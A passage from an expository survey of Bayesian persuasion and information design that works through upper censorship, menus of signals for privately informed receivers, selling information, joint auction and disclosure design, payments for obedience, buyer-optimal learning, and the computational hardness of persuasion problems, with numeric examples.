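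If g′/g falls as r rises, the bracket has this pattern, or never changes sign, for every ρ. Such a density is called *log-concave*, as normal and uniform densities are. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that upper censorship is optimal for every prior and every constant ρ if and only if g is log-concave. If g is log-convex, meaning that g′/g rises, the sender should pool the low states instead. An exponential density is both log-concave and log-convex, so she should reveal either everything or nothing.

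In the earlier example, the government's best policy had a cutoff of 1/4 and a pooled mean of 5/8. Citizens' thresholds had density 6r(1 − r), which is log-concave, so the government would gain nothing by asking citizens for their thresholds. If it also cared about citizens' payoffs, with ρ = 1, its best cutoff would rise to about 0.42.

A sender also discloses more when receivers are more reluctant. Kolotilin and colleagues use this to question a study of the 1999 Russian parliamentary elections, which found that access to NTV, the only independent national television channel, reduced the vote for the government's party. If the government controlled access, it would have allowed NTV only where support for its party was already low. Low support could then have caused access to NTV, rather than the reverse.

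If the sender knows the receiver's type, the signal that is best for the sender may leave the receiver no better off, so he has no reason to listen. A receiver with private information usually gains something from the signal. That gain matters in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (2024), where the receiver also chooses how much effort to put into listening, which determines the probability that he takes in the message.

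### The parallel in auctions

This resembles the earlier result that a seller with symmetric bidders loses nothing by making honest reporting each bidder's best choice whatever rivals report (*dominant-strategy* implementation), rather than only on average (*Bayesian* implementation). Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent in 2010, and Alex Gershkov and coauthors in 2013, showed the same for a range of settings with payments and linear payoffs.

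For example, suppose each of two bidders has a high or a low value with equal probability. The table gives a bidder's chance of winning under two rules:

| His report and his rival's | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| High, high | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| High, low | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Low, high | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Low, low | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under both rules, a high report wins 45% of the time on average and a low report 35%, so suitable payments make honest reporting the best choice on average. But under the first rule, a bidder who knew that his rival had reported a high value would have a better chance of winning with a low report than with a high one, and no payments could then keep both types honest. The second rule avoids this problem.

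In persuasion, the state takes the place of the rival's report. Under a menu, more reluctant types need only act less often on average over the states, while under a public signal they must do so in every state. Kolotilin and colleagues point out that the proofs of both equivalences rely on majorization.

### More than two actions

Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) show in the supplement to their published paper that the equivalence no longer holds when the receiver has a third action. Suppose, as in a similar example of theirs, that a software company offers a free basic plan and a premium plan, and earns money only from premium. Quality is uniform between 0 and 1. Keen customers want the basic plan if expected quality is at least 0.4 and the premium plan if it is at least 0.7. For hesitant customers, these thresholds are 0.5 and 0.8. Each customer's gain from moving up to a plan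 is expected quality minus the threshold for that plan.

If at most half of the customers are keen, the best single signal reveals whether quality is above 0.6. Expected quality is then 0.8 after good news, and both types buy the premium plan 40% of the time. The company can do better with a menu of two reports:

| Advice | Report for keen customers | Report for hesitant customers |
|---|---|---|
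| Premium | Quality above 0.56 | Quality above 0.6 |
| Basic | Quality between 0.4 and 0.5 | Quality between 0.56 and 0.6 |
| Neither | All other cases | Quality below 0.56 |

Keen customers now buy the premium plan 44% of the time. Their report sometimes sends them to the premium plan when the basic one would suit them better, which lowers their average payoff by 0.0048. But they also learn from it when quality is between 0.4 and 0.5, which is worth 0.005 to them and nothing to hesitant customers. Hesitant customers are indifferent between the reports. If customers had only two actions to choose from, the company would have no second piece of advice to offset the loss.

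*Optimal Disclosure of Information to Privately Informed Agents* (Candogan and Strack, 2021) works out the best menu of signals for a buyer who can take zero, one or two units of a good and whose taste is one of three equally likely types. The keenest type buys two units whenever quality is above 0.06, while the least keen type buys nothing when quality is very low or very high. Pooling some very high quality states with very low ones makes the least keen type's signal less useful to the keener types, who might otherwise ask for it. The keenest type is indifferent between all three reports, so the binding constraints differ from those in a standard sale, where the seller usually has to worry only about a buyer posing as the next type down.

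Candogan and Strack also find how much a sender can lose by using a single signal instead of a menu. If her payoff is never negative and there are n types, she can show everyone the signal meant for the type that contributes most to her payoff, and earn at least 1/n of what the menu earns. In their worst case, all types have the same preferences and value every signal on the menu equally, so they have no reason to lie, but the sender wants each type to take a different action. The best single signal then earns only 1/n of what the menu earns.

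The signals on a menu can also be more complicated than those for a receiver without private information. Candogan and Strack show that a sender may need up to n + 2 messages within a pooled interval, rather than two. Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Constrained Information Design*, give a similar limit for finitely many states: an optimal signal needs at most one posterior belief for each state and one for each constraint. It may need fewer, as in their example where two are enough even though the prosecutor must give the judge at least as much useful information as the judge could find on his own.

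### Selling information

Menus also matter when the designer charges for information. *How to Sell Information Optimally* (2020) points out that a data seller doesn't care what the buyer does with a report. She earns only what the buyer pays for it, and nobody would need to buy her data if she published it.

Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Alex Smolin solved the case of two states and two actions in 2018. They found that the seller often earns the most by selling only complete information, but sometimes earns more by also selling a partial report, according to *Is Selling Complete Information (Approximately) Optimal?* (Bergemann, Cai and colleagues, 2022).

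Suppose a lender gains 1 from a correct decision on a loan and 0 from a wrong one. Half of lenders are optimistic and think the borrower will repay with probability 0.8. The other half are cautious and put the probability at 0.4. Without a report, an optimist lends and is right 80% of the time, while a cautious lender refuses and is right 60% of the time. A complete report is therefore worth 0.2 to the optimist and 0.4 to the cautious lender. If the seller charges 0.2, both types buy, and if she charges 0.4, only the cautious lenders do, so she earns an average of 0.2 per lender at either price.

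The seller can add a cheaper, partial report that flags half of the bad borrowers and none of the good ones. This report raises either lender's chance of being right by 0.1. If she charges 0.1 for it and 0.4 for the complete report, optimists buy the partial report, cautious lenders are willing to buy the complete one, and she earns 0.25 per lender.

Unlike the seller of a single good, a data seller can gain from offering a menu, because information is worth most to an undecided buyer and less to one who is more certain in either direction. The least eager buyers are therefore at both ends of the range of beliefs, and they want different information, so an optimistic lender, for example, will pay only for information that could reveal bad news about a borrower.

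With two states and two actions, a seller who offers only complete information always earns at least half of the maximum revenue. Bergemann, Cai and colleagues prove that with two states and more actions, the maximum can exceed the revenue from selling only complete information by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of actions, and the best menu may need a number of reports that grows at least as fast. With three states and only three actions, both the factor and the number of reports can be arbitrarily large.

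*Selling Information to a Competitor* (2025) finds that a seller who competes with the buyer also needs to offer only reports that are always right in at least one state, like the lender's cheaper report. In some cases, though, she does better by withholding all her information.

These menus are designed for buyers who each take only one report. *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* (2026) allows a buyer to purchase several, including repeated copies with independent errors. In the loan example, two copies of the cheaper report would catch 75% of bad borrowers for a total of 0.2. A cautious lender would gain 0.05 by buying them instead of the complete report, and the seller's revenue would fall to 0.15 per lender, less than she earned without the menu.

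### Choosing between a menu and a single signal

A designer can use a single signal without further checks if she doesn't charge for information, the receiver has two actions, and payoffs are linear in the state. Otherwise, she can take the best menu she has found and check whether each type would still be honest and obedient after seeing the recommendations for all the other types. If so, she can publish all the recommendations. The company's menu fails this test because keen customers who saw the other report would switch to the basic plan whenever quality was between 0.56 and 0.6.

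The supplement gives a simpler test for the case of two actions. A menu is equivalent to a public signal, state by state, if and only if more reluctant types are no more likely to act than less reluctant ones in every state. This holds even if payoffs are not linear in the state, as long as they rise with the state and fall with the type. Menus of cutoff tests always meet this condition, and so does every incentive-compatible menu when there are only two states. With three or more states and nonlinear payoffs, a menu can violate it, and then no public signal is equivalent to that menu.

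The designer can work out what she loses if the menu fails by comparing it with the best single signal. To find that signal when only the posterior mean matters, she averages her payoff over the types at each posterior mean and solves an ordinary persuasion problem with a price function. If half of the company's customers are keen, the menu raises premium sales from 40% to 42% of customers. But it works only if customers can't compare reports, since keen customers who saw both would buy the premium plan 40% of the time.

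## Using information and incentives together

Many designers control both what people know and what they can choose. An online shop decides what to stock, what to charge and which product to recommend to each visitor. An adviser can get a client to follow a recommendation by paying him as well as informing him. In other markets, one party controls the information and another controls the choices, as when a review site decides what shoppers learn and a shop then sets its price.

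### A seller who controls both

When a seller faces one buyer whose value for a good is uniform between 0 and 1, she earns 1/2 by hiding all information about that value from him, compared with an average of 1/4 if he knows it. She can't earn more than 1/2 on average, because that is the good's average value to him.

With two such bidders, silence still earns 1/2, but it wastes the chance to give the good to whoever values it more. The seller can instead tell each bidder only whether his value is above some cutoff a, and offer the good at a price of (1 + a)/2, which is the average value above the cutoff. If both bidders want it, she tosses a coin. She makes a sale unless both values are below a, so her revenue is

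(1 − a²) × (1 + a)/2.

Revenue peaks at 16/27, or about 0.593, when a = 1/3 and the price is 2/3. No other design that treats the two bidders alike earns more. The bidders keep no surplus, because the winner pays exactly what he expects the good to be worth.

The gain can be much larger when a few bidders have far higher values than the rest. Bergemann and colleagues return to their example with five bidders and V(t) = t⁴ and find that the best joint design sorts bidders into just two groups. The seller tells each bidder only whether he is in the top 26%, and charges about 0.60. The table compares this with the designs from earlier sections:

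| What the seller chooses | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Nothing (informed bidders, no reserve price) | 0.278 |
| The auction only | 0.324 |
| The information only | 0.326 |
| Both | 0.466 |

### Why some pooling always pays

Bergemann and colleagues prove that when a seller chooses both the information and the allocation, and values and qualities vary continuously, every optimal design consists entirely of such pools. It never has a range of ranks over which buyers learn their exact values and are treated differently.

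To see why, suppose two bidders have uniformly distributed values, each knows his own value, and the bidder with the higher value wins. The seller can change her design in two steps on a short interval of ranks from t to t + d.

First, she gives everyone in the interval the same chance of winning, without changing what they know. She loses d³/6 per bidder because the chances of winning no longer rise with the virtual values. In general, the loss is at most the product of three small numbers: the spread of virtual values in the interval, the spread of chances of winning, and the interval's width.

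Second, she tells the bidders in the interval only that they are in it. The chance of winning now jumps by d/2 at rank t. Before this step, she could charge only t per unit for that jump, because the lowest bidder in the interval had to be willing to pay. Now everyone in the interval expects a value of t + d/2, so she can charge d/2 more per unit. She collects the increase from all the bidders above t, which gives her

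(d/2) × (d/2) × (1 − t).

Only two of these factors are small. With t = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the first step loses about 0.00017 and the second gains 0.00125. If the interval is a tenth as wide, the gain is a hundredth as large and the loss is a thousandth as large. The gain therefore always exceeds the loss on a short enough interval, and in this example it does so on an interval of any width.

Each change has only a third-order effect without the other. Pooling only the chances of winning loses d³/6, and pooling only the information gains d³/12. With other distributions, either effect can have the opposite sign, which is why full separation or full disclosure can be best for a designer who controls just one of the two.

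The seller's optimal design also pools the same buyers in information and in allocation. The seller gains nothing from giving buyers information that doesn't change their choices, or from offering different goods to buyers who expect the same value.

### Short menus

The same reasoning applies to a firm that designs a product line. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025), in *Screening with Persuasion*, study a seller who can make goods of any quality, offers every buyer the same menu and decides what each buyer learns about their own taste for quality. They have in mind online platforms, where recommendations are personalized but prices usually aren't.

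Suppose that buyers' tastes v are uniform between 0 and 1, and that a good of quality q is worth vq to a buyer and costs q²/2 to make. If buyers know their tastes, the seller's best menu offers a continuous range of qualities. A buyer with taste v above 1/2 gets quality 2v − 1, the rest buy nothing, and profit is 1/12 per buyer. If the seller also controls what buyers learn about their tastes, she makes a single product of quality 2/3, recommends it to the two-thirds of buyers with the highest tastes, and charges 4/9. Those buyers' tastes average 2/3, so a buyer who knows only that the product was recommended expects it to be worth exactly 4/9 and is just willing to pay.

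| | Share who buy | Profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers know their tastes | 1/2 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| Seller controls the information | 2/3 | 0.148 | 0 | 0.148 |

Total surplus rises although buyers know less and have fewer options. When buyers are informed, the monopolist shuts out half of them and lowers the quality that most of the others get, whereas the single product shuts out only a third. But the seller takes the whole gain, plus the surplus that buyers had when they were informed.

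Bergemann and colleagues prove that offering a single product is best if the marginal cost of quality is linear or rises at an increasing rate, and if the density of tastes is concave wherever it is decreasing. The second condition rules out long upper tails. Outside these conditions, the best menu may include more products, but the number is always finite if tastes and qualities are bounded.

The steps between products in an optimal menu must also get larger as quality rises. If the seller merges two neighbouring products, and the buyers they serve, she can charge more per unit for the step up to the lower product but must charge less per unit for the step from the lower product to the higher one. The merger is profitable when the lower step is at least as large as the higher one. Bergemann and colleagues give mobile data plans of 3, 15 and 50 gigabytes as an example of a menu with growing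 steps. The rule also limits the number of products in an optimal menu when the seller has a fixed stock. If her best good has five times the quality of her worst, the menu has at most four products.

The result can also hold when there are finitely many tastes. If the values are equally spaced and equally likely, merging the lowest two beats full disclosure when there are at least five values. For unequal probabilities, Bergemann and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a value is, which equals log₂ n bits for n equally likely values. Full disclosure cannot be optimal if the values are equally spaced and their entropy exceeds a threshold between log₂ 8 and log₂ 9 bits.

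These results depend on the assumption that buyers agree on which good is better but differ in how much they will pay for it. If buyers instead wanted different varieties and would all pay the same for their favourite, the seller would do best to tell each buyer everything and charge one price. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that film recommendations are closer to this second case.

The seller must also be unable to charge for the information itself. Suppose she could charge each of the two uniform bidders an entry fee before he learned anything. She would promise full disclosure and an ordinary second-price auction, from which each bidder expects to gain 1/6, and set the fee at 1/6. She would expect 1/3 from the auction and 1/3 from the fees. This total of 2/3 is the entire expected value of giving the good to the bidder who values it most, so she would have no reason to pool values. Bergemann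 and colleagues leave out such fees because platforms usually bundle their recommendations with the goods.

### Treating identical bidders differently

In the design that earned 0.593 from two bidders, the seller keeps the good when both values are below 1/3, even though either bidder would have liked it. This happens one time in nine. She can't sell it at a low price in those cases, because bidders with higher values would then claim to have low ones.

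She can avoid the problem by informing only one of the bidders. Suppose Ann learns nothing, while Bob learns whether his value is above 1/2. The seller first offers the good to Bob for 3/4, which he accepts half the time. If he declines, she offers it to Ann for 1/2, and Ann always accepts. Revenue is

½ × ¾ + ½ × ½ = 0.625.

The seller always sells, and she receives the full expected value of the good in each case. Ann doesn't need any information, because knowing whether Bob's value is above or below her average is enough.

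Bergemann and Pesendorfer (2001, journal version 2007) showed in *Information structures in optimal auctions* that this asymmetry is a general feature of the best joint design. In their model, the seller chooses how precisely each bidder learns his value, as well as who gets the good and at what price. In an optimal design each bidder learns only which of finitely many intervals contains his value, and the intervals differ between bidders. The seller can carry out the design by making take-it-or-leave-it offers to one bidder at a time, as she does with Bob and Ann.

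Myerson's optimal auctions handicap a bidder only if his distribution of values differs from the others'. Here the bidders start out identical and the seller makes them different. An auction house or government that has to treat bidders alike would therefore lose revenue, at least 0.032 (about 5%) in this example.

### Paying for obedience

A sender may also be able to reward the receiver for following her advice. In the model of Dughmi and colleagues, the sender commits to a signal and to a payment for each action. The receiver collects the payment for an action only if she recommended it and he takes it.

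The obedience constraints still apply, with the payments added to the receiver's side. Dughmi and colleagues move these constraints into the objective, a method named after Joseph-Louis Lagrange. Each constraint gets a price λ(i, j), which measures how much the sender would gain if the receiver's reluctance to take action i rather than j fell by one unit. If s(i) and r(i) are the sender's and receiver's payoffs from action i in a given state, the best rule recommends, in every state, the action with the highest value of

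s(i) + Σ λ(i, j) [r(i) − r(j)],

where the sum runs over the alternatives j.

Without payments, the sender has to find the multipliers λ separately for each problem. Allowing payments in either direction largely determines them. She can relax all of the constraints on action i by one unit by paying one unit of money, so the multipliers for each action must add up to 1. If the sum were above 1, she would gain by paying without limit, and if it were below 1, she would gain by charging without limit.

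With two actions, each price is therefore 1, and the expression becomes s(i) + r(i) − r(j). The sum r(i) + r(j) doesn't depend on what the sender recommends, so adding it changes nothing. The best rule maximises

s(i) + 2r(i).

With n actions that look alike under the prior, each price is 1/(n − 1). Similar steps show that the weight on the receiver's payoff is n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two actions and about 1.11 for ten. The prior affects how much the sender pays but not what she recommends.

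The weight is not 1, because the sender cannot always profit by recommending an action that raises her payoff by more than it lowers the receiver's and compensating him for the loss. An example shows why. An adviser's client must choose between two funds, each of which is independently good or bad with equal probability. The client gets 1 from a good fund and 0 from a bad one. The adviser earns a commission c on a bad fund and nothing on a good one.

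Without payments, she can do no better than recommend at random, which earns her the commission half the time, for an average of c/2. With payments, she could recommend the bad fund whenever the two differ, raising the frequency of bad recommendations from 1/2 to 3/4. But the client would know that the recommended fund is good only 1/4 of the time and the other fund 3/4 of the time, so she would have to pay him 1/2 to follow her advice. She would be paying 1/2 to raise the frequency of bad recommendations by 1/4, so each extra one would cost her 2.

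The client loses 1 each time the adviser steers him to a bad fund instead of a good one. He also learns more from her advice about where the good fund is, which raises his payoff from disobeying by 1. She has to compensate him for both. If her commission is 3, paying him raises her average payoff from 1.5 to 1.75. If it is 1.5, paying him would lower her average payoff from 0.75 to 0.625, even though the bad fund still creates the larger combined payoff.

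Dughmi and colleagues prove that this all-or-nothing choice holds whenever the actions are independent and identically distributed and the sender can't charge the receiver. Her optimal choice is either to pay nothing and use the best ordinary signal, or to use the rule with weight n/(n − 1) and pay whatever obedience requires. In the example, she switches from one to the other at a commission of 2.

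In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026), the players can instead commit to payments but not to what they disclose. These payments can depend on the action but not directly on the message, yet they can still match a persuasion scheme's payments for compliance and leave the receiver with the same information.

### Charging the judge

Suppose a conviction is worth 1 to the prosecutor and a correct verdict is worth 1 to the judge. Without payments, the prosecutor gets a conviction 60% of the time, so her payoff is 0.6.

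Even if the law allowed it, the prosecutor would not gain by offering the judge money to convict. If the defendant is guilty, their two payoffs add up to at most 2. If he is innocent, they add up to 1 whatever the verdict. The average total is therefore at most 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3, and payments between the two can't change that limit. The judge can secure 0.7 by always acquitting, and an offer of money can't lower that. This leaves the prosecutor at most 0.6, which she already gets without paying.

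She could get the same payoff by paying the judge instead of investigating. If she paid him 0.4 for each conviction, he would convict everyone and she would keep 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The payoffs are equal because the judge loses exactly as much from convicting one more innocent person as she gains from it. If a conviction were worth 2 to her, she would get 1.2 from the best investigation alone and 1.6 by paying for every conviction.

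The answer changes if she can charge the judge. The rule for two actions then says to maximise her payoff plus twice his:

| | Convict | Acquit |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 |
| Innocent | 1 | 2 |

She therefore reveals the truth. The judge is then certain to be right if he follows her advice and wrong if he rejects it, so she can charge him 1 for following it. She gets a conviction 30% of the time and the fee every time, for an expected total of 1.3.

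The judge ends up with nothing, although he could have had 0.7 by acquitting everyone without listening. He can't do that in this model, because he owes the fee whenever the prosecutor recommends "acquit" and he acquits, even if he would have acquitted anyway. If he could refuse the whole arrangement, he would have to get at least 0.7 from it, and the prosecutor would be back to 0.6.

Dughmi and colleagues acknowledge that charges make little sense when the advice isn't binding. They are more natural when the sender controls access to the actions, as when a manager recommends one of her own funds and collects a fee from anyone who invests. Even payments that average zero can depend on this control, since the sender charges for some actions to pay for others. In one of their examples, the sender's payoff is 1/2 if she can't charge, 1 if payments must average zero and 3/2 if they are unrestricted.

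### When the buyer's side chooses the information

So far, one party has controlled both information and incentives. In *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, Roesler and Szentes (2017) divide them between two parties. A buyer doesn't yet know his value for a good, and he or someone acting for him, such as a review site, chooses a signal about it. A monopolist sees which signal was chosen, but not the message the buyer receives, and sets a price.

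If the buyer's value is uniform on [0, 1], the seller charges 1/2 whether the buyer learns his value exactly or learns nothing about it. The buyer can do better by learning just enough about his value to keep the price down.

Suppose he learns only whether his value is above a cutoff c. His posterior mean is then c/2 or (1 + c)/2. The seller can charge c/2 and always sell, or charge (1 + c)/2 and sell with probability 1 − c. She is indifferent when

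c/2 = (1 − c)(1 + c)/2,

which gives c ≈ 0.618. If she then chooses the lower price, the buyer pays 0.309 for a good worth 1/2 on average, and his surplus is 0.191.

More messages allow a lower price, and the same indifference leads to the best signal. Let π be the seller's profit under some signal. No price can earn her more than π, so for every price s,

s × (probability that the posterior mean is at least s) ≤ π.

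The probability can therefore be at most π/s. A signal that reaches this limit at every price from π up to some highest posterior mean B makes her indifferent between all of those prices. Its distribution function is

G(s) = 1 − π/s for s between π and B,

with the remaining probability, π/B, on B itself. Economists call this an *equal-revenue distribution*. The demand it generates is unit-elastic, meaning that a small percentage rise in price loses the same percentage of sales.

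If the seller charges π, the lowest price in the range, the buyer always accepts, so he gets the good's average value minus π. Roesler and Szentes prove that any signal that gives the seller a profit of π can be replaced by an equal-revenue signal with the same profit and at least as much surplus for the buyer. The replacement is less dispersed than the original, so it is also feasible. The buyer therefore only has to find the smallest feasible π.

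Two conditions determine it. The posterior means have to average 1/2:

π + ∫ (π/s) ds = π + π ln(B/π) = 1/2, where the integral runs from π to B.

They must also form a mean-preserving contraction of the prior, which limits the area under G up to any x:

x − π − π ln(x/π) ≤ x²/2.

A low π requires a high B to keep the average at 1/2, which spreads out the posterior means. The second condition limits that spread. The smallest π that satisfies both conditions is about 0.204, with B at about 0.87. The second condition then binds at x ≈ 0.715, so the signal never gives the same message to values on opposite sides of that point.

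| What the buyer learns | Price | Seller's profit | Buyer's surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His exact value | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Whether it is above 0.618 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.191 | 0.500 |
| The best signal for him | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.296 | 0.500 |

The buyer buys after every message, including the 20% of the time when his true value is below the price, so what he learns never changes his decision. The information is useful to him only because the seller would lose customers if she charged more.

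The signal that is best for the buyer is also the worst for the seller. Any signal that left her with less than 0.204 would have an equal-revenue replacement that gave her the same profit, and no equal-revenue signal with a profit that low is feasible. She is therefore guaranteed at least 0.204 whatever the buyer learns. Such guarantees matter to designers who don't know what information people have. Roesler and Szentes show that any split totaling at most 1/2 can arise under some signal, provided the buyer gets at least zero and the seller at least 0.204.

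The buyer's gain depends on the seller setting her price after he chooses his signal. If she could commit to a price first, his choice of signal could not influence it, and he would only find out whether his value exceeded it. She would charge 1/2, and his surplus would fall back to 0.125.

A buyer who could choose the distribution of his values, and not just what he learns about them, would choose a distribution of the same shape. Condorelli and Szentes (2016), in *Buyer-Optimal Demand and Monopoly Pricing*, allow any distribution between 0 and 1. No prior limits how far he can spread his values, so he sets B = 1. His surplus is π ln(1/π), which is largest at π = 1/e. The price, the seller's profit and the buyer's surplus are then all 1/e, or about 0.37.

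The mathematics also changes when different parties control the information and the mechanism. A seller who controls both can restrict her search to extreme points. Bergemann and colleagues explain that this shortcut fails when the seller chooses the mechanism in response to someone else's signal. The equal-revenue distribution illustrates the failure because it spreads the posterior means continuously over a range without revealing the true values there.

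*Information Design in Optimal Auctions* (2020) finds that when a seller responds to several bidders with her best auction, the best signal for the bidders is no longer the worst one for the seller. The seller's worst signal treats the bidders alike, but the bidders gain more in total from receiving different kinds of information, both in a case with two bidders and in one where their number grows without limit. *Bidder-Optimal Information Structures* (2024) describes how the best signal for bidders limits the seller's use of reserve prices. This signal raises the bidders' surplus while avoiding, as far as possible, cases in which the seller refuses to sell. Bidders with the lowest and highest values learn them exactly, and only those in between receive distorted information.

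## Problems with many actions or several dimensions

When an adviser compares two stocks, each of which may be low, medium or high, her linear programme has 18 variables. With ten stocks it has 590,490, and with twenty it has about 70 billion. Using posterior means doesn't simplify her problem, because the investor compares the stocks and needs an expected return for each.

### Recommending an action as awarding a prize

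Dughmi and Xu found a shortcut for actions whose payoffs are independent and identically distributed. They treat each action as a bidder in an auction, its payoffs as the bidder's type, and recommending the action as awarding that bidder the item.

The adviser can treat all stocks alike, because averaging an optimal scheme over every relabelling of the stocks gives another optimal scheme. Let q(j) be the probability that a stock has type j, and x(j) the probability that a given stock has type j and the adviser recommends it. A stock of type j then "wins" the recommendation with probability x(j)/q(j). Border's theorem describes which winning probabilities are possible, and a computer can check its conditions quickly. The adviser only has to choose three numbers, the values of x(j), however many stocks there are. The obedience constraint reduces to requiring that the recommended stock's expected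 return be at least the prior mean.

In the earlier example, the adviser gained only from medium stocks, and her best scheme for two stocks earned 5/9. With ten stocks, she again recommends a medium one whenever there is one. At least one stock is medium with probability 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, so she earns about 0.983.

She can also use a cruder scheme that flags each stock without looking at the others. Ten analysts who each knew about one stock could carry it out without talking to one another. Suppose she flags three-tenths of medium stocks and nothing else, so that each stock has a 10% chance of a flag. At least one stock gets a flag 65% of the time, and the investor picks a flagged one. Otherwise he picks a stock with a 26% chance of being medium. She earns 0.74 on average. Dughmi and Xu prove that the best scheme of this kind earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum if payoffs are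 never negative.

### Where the analogy with auctions ends

If the stocks are independent but have different distributions, Dughmi and Xu prove that computing the adviser's best payoff is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known method solves such problems in *polynomial time*, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The matching auction is still easy to solve, because Border's theorem extends to independent bidders with different distributions and Myerson's seller only has to compare their ironed virtual values.

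The difference comes from the incentive constraints. A bidder deciding whether to be honest cares about his own chance of winning and his own payment, so his constraints don't depend on the losers' types. An investor who receives a recommendation compares that stock with every stock the adviser passed over, so the adviser has to keep track of what each recommendation reveals about all the other stocks. If the stocks are identical, symmetry and the prior determine this once she has chosen x, but if they differ, she has to work with the whole table.

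Optimising over that table can involve a hard counting problem. The problem is to give each number in a list a plus or minus sign at random and find the average size of the total, ignoring the total's sign. For 1, 2 and 3, the possible sizes are 0, 2, 4 and 6, all equally likely, so the average is 3. Fifty numbers have more than a quadrillion sign patterns. If a sender gains the total when she sends the message "plus" and loses it when she sends "minus", her best scheme is to announce the total's sign, and her expected gain is exactly this average. Optimising over everything that signals can reveal about many actions is therefore as hard as computing the average, even when the actions are identical. Dughmi and Xu's method for identical stocks works only because it needs a small, symmetric part of the table.

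Their result concerns the value of the best scheme. They leave open whether some procedure could produce optimal advice in each case without computing that value, as Myerson's auction produces optimal allocations.

### Advice from a sample

A sender can still get close to the best payoff if she can draw random states from the prior. Dughmi and Xu's method works even when the actions' payoffs are correlated:

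1. She observes the real state and draws many more states from the prior.
2. She puts the real state at a random place in the list and treats every state on the list as equally likely.
3. She solves the linear programme for that list, allowing recommendations that fall short of the receiver's best action by up to ε.
4. She sends the recommendation that the solution gives for the real state.

The real state is also drawn from the prior, so it is statistically indistinguishable from the other states on the list. Advice that is nearly obedient on the list is therefore nearly obedient overall. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the sender's average payoff is within ε of that from the best exactly obedient scheme, and the receiver could gain at most ε by switching from a recommended action to another. The running time is polynomial in the number of actions and 1/ε, and doesn't depend on the number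 of states.

The method needs slack in both obedience and payoff. The prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge exactly indifferent, so a prosecutor who slightly overestimated the share of guilty defendants would never get a conviction. She could protect herself with a small margin, but Dughmi and Xu construct priors for which a margin doesn't help. Even with only two actions and two states, a scheme that must guarantee exact obedience can need arbitrarily many samples to get close to the best payoff. A scheme that must achieve exactly the best payoff has a similar problem.

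### Asking the receiver makes the problem easier

Persuasion also becomes harder when the receiver has private information. Suppose he has ten possible types and three actions. Each type may respond differently to a message, so a sender who uses the same signal for every type may need a message for each of the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of responses. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design*, report that the sender's best signal is NP-hard even to approximate. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee the sender any fixed percentage of the maximum payoff, however small.

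The problem becomes tractable if the sender can ask for the receiver's type before observing the state. She offers a menu with one signal for each type, and each signal only has to recommend an action to its intended type. With twenty states, she chooses 10 × 20 × 3 = 600 probabilities, one for each combination of type, state and action. Myerson's combined constraints ensure that the receiver can't gain by lying, disobeying or doing both. The result is a linear programme of polynomial size.

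The sender also earns at least as much from the menu as from the best single signal, because the sender could offer that signal to every type. Castiglioni and colleagues point to a precedent in mechanism design, where finding the best menu of fixed outcomes is NP-hard but finding the best menu of lotteries takes polynomial time.

The method extends to several receivers who each have two actions and don't care what the others do. The sender privately recommends an action to each receiver. If her payoff depends only on how many receivers take the action she wants, or if each additional receiver who takes it is worth more to her than the last, she can find the best scheme in polynomial time. If each additional receiver is worth less than the last, she can guarantee about 63% of the maximum payoff in polynomial time, and no polynomial-time method can guarantee more unless P = NP.

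### Overlapping audiences and divided sources

Other people may see a message meant for one receiver. Zabarnyi (2026), in *Designing Information in a Forest*, studies organisations in which supervisors see what their subordinates learn. In one example, a supplier's product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the supplier needs at least two of three managers to buy it. Ann buys if the probability that it is good is at least 1/2, while Bob and Carl each require at least 2/3.

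| Who sees what | Chance that at least two buy |
|---|---|
| Each manager sees only his or her own message | 1 |
| Ann also sees Bob's and Carl's messages | 5/6 |
| Ann sees both, and Bob also sees Carl's | 3/4 |

With private messages, the supplier tells Ann nothing. It reassures both Bob and Carl if the product is good, and one of them at random if it is bad. If Ann could see that the supplier had reassured only one of them, she would know the product was bad.

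Zabarnyi finds polynomial-time methods when nobody has more than one direct supervisor and the sender's payoff either depends only on the number of buyers or is a sum of separate amounts for each buyer. If each extra buyer is worth more than the last, the problem is NP-hard, although it is easy with private messages. Even with chains of three people, no polynomial-time method can get as close to the maximum as the sender likes, unless P = NP. If people can have several direct supervisors, the same limit holds when only the number of buyers matters.

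The sources of information may be separate as well. *Persuasion by Parts* (Jia, Wang and Xu, 2026) considers a buyer who adopts a system if its components are expected to stay within a shared budget, such as a limit on total weight. Suppose each of two independent parts is equally likely to be light, 1 unit under its share of the budget, or heavy, 2 units over. A laboratory that tested both could approve every system except those with two heavy parts. The approved systems would meet the budget on average, and the buyer would adopt 3/4 of the time. If a separate laboratory tests each part, the buyer adopts at most 3/5 of the time. The best plan is then for one laboratory to report nothing and the other to pass every light part and a fifth of the heavy ones.

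Jia and colleagues prove that for independent parts and a known threshold, separate testing achieves at least 1/36 of the square of the joint maximum. In this example, that guarantees an adoption rate of only 1/64. The bound is useful mainly because it doesn't shrink as the number of parts grows. No such bound holds for correlated parts, where separate testing can achieve almost nothing even if joint testing achieves 1/2.

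A problem's difficulty can also depend on how compactly it is described. *Bayesian Persuasion with a Risk-Conscious Receiver* (2026) finds that the problem is computationally hard when the receiver's attitude to risk is given in compressed form, but this result doesn't apply when the data are written out in a table.

### Messages about several qualities

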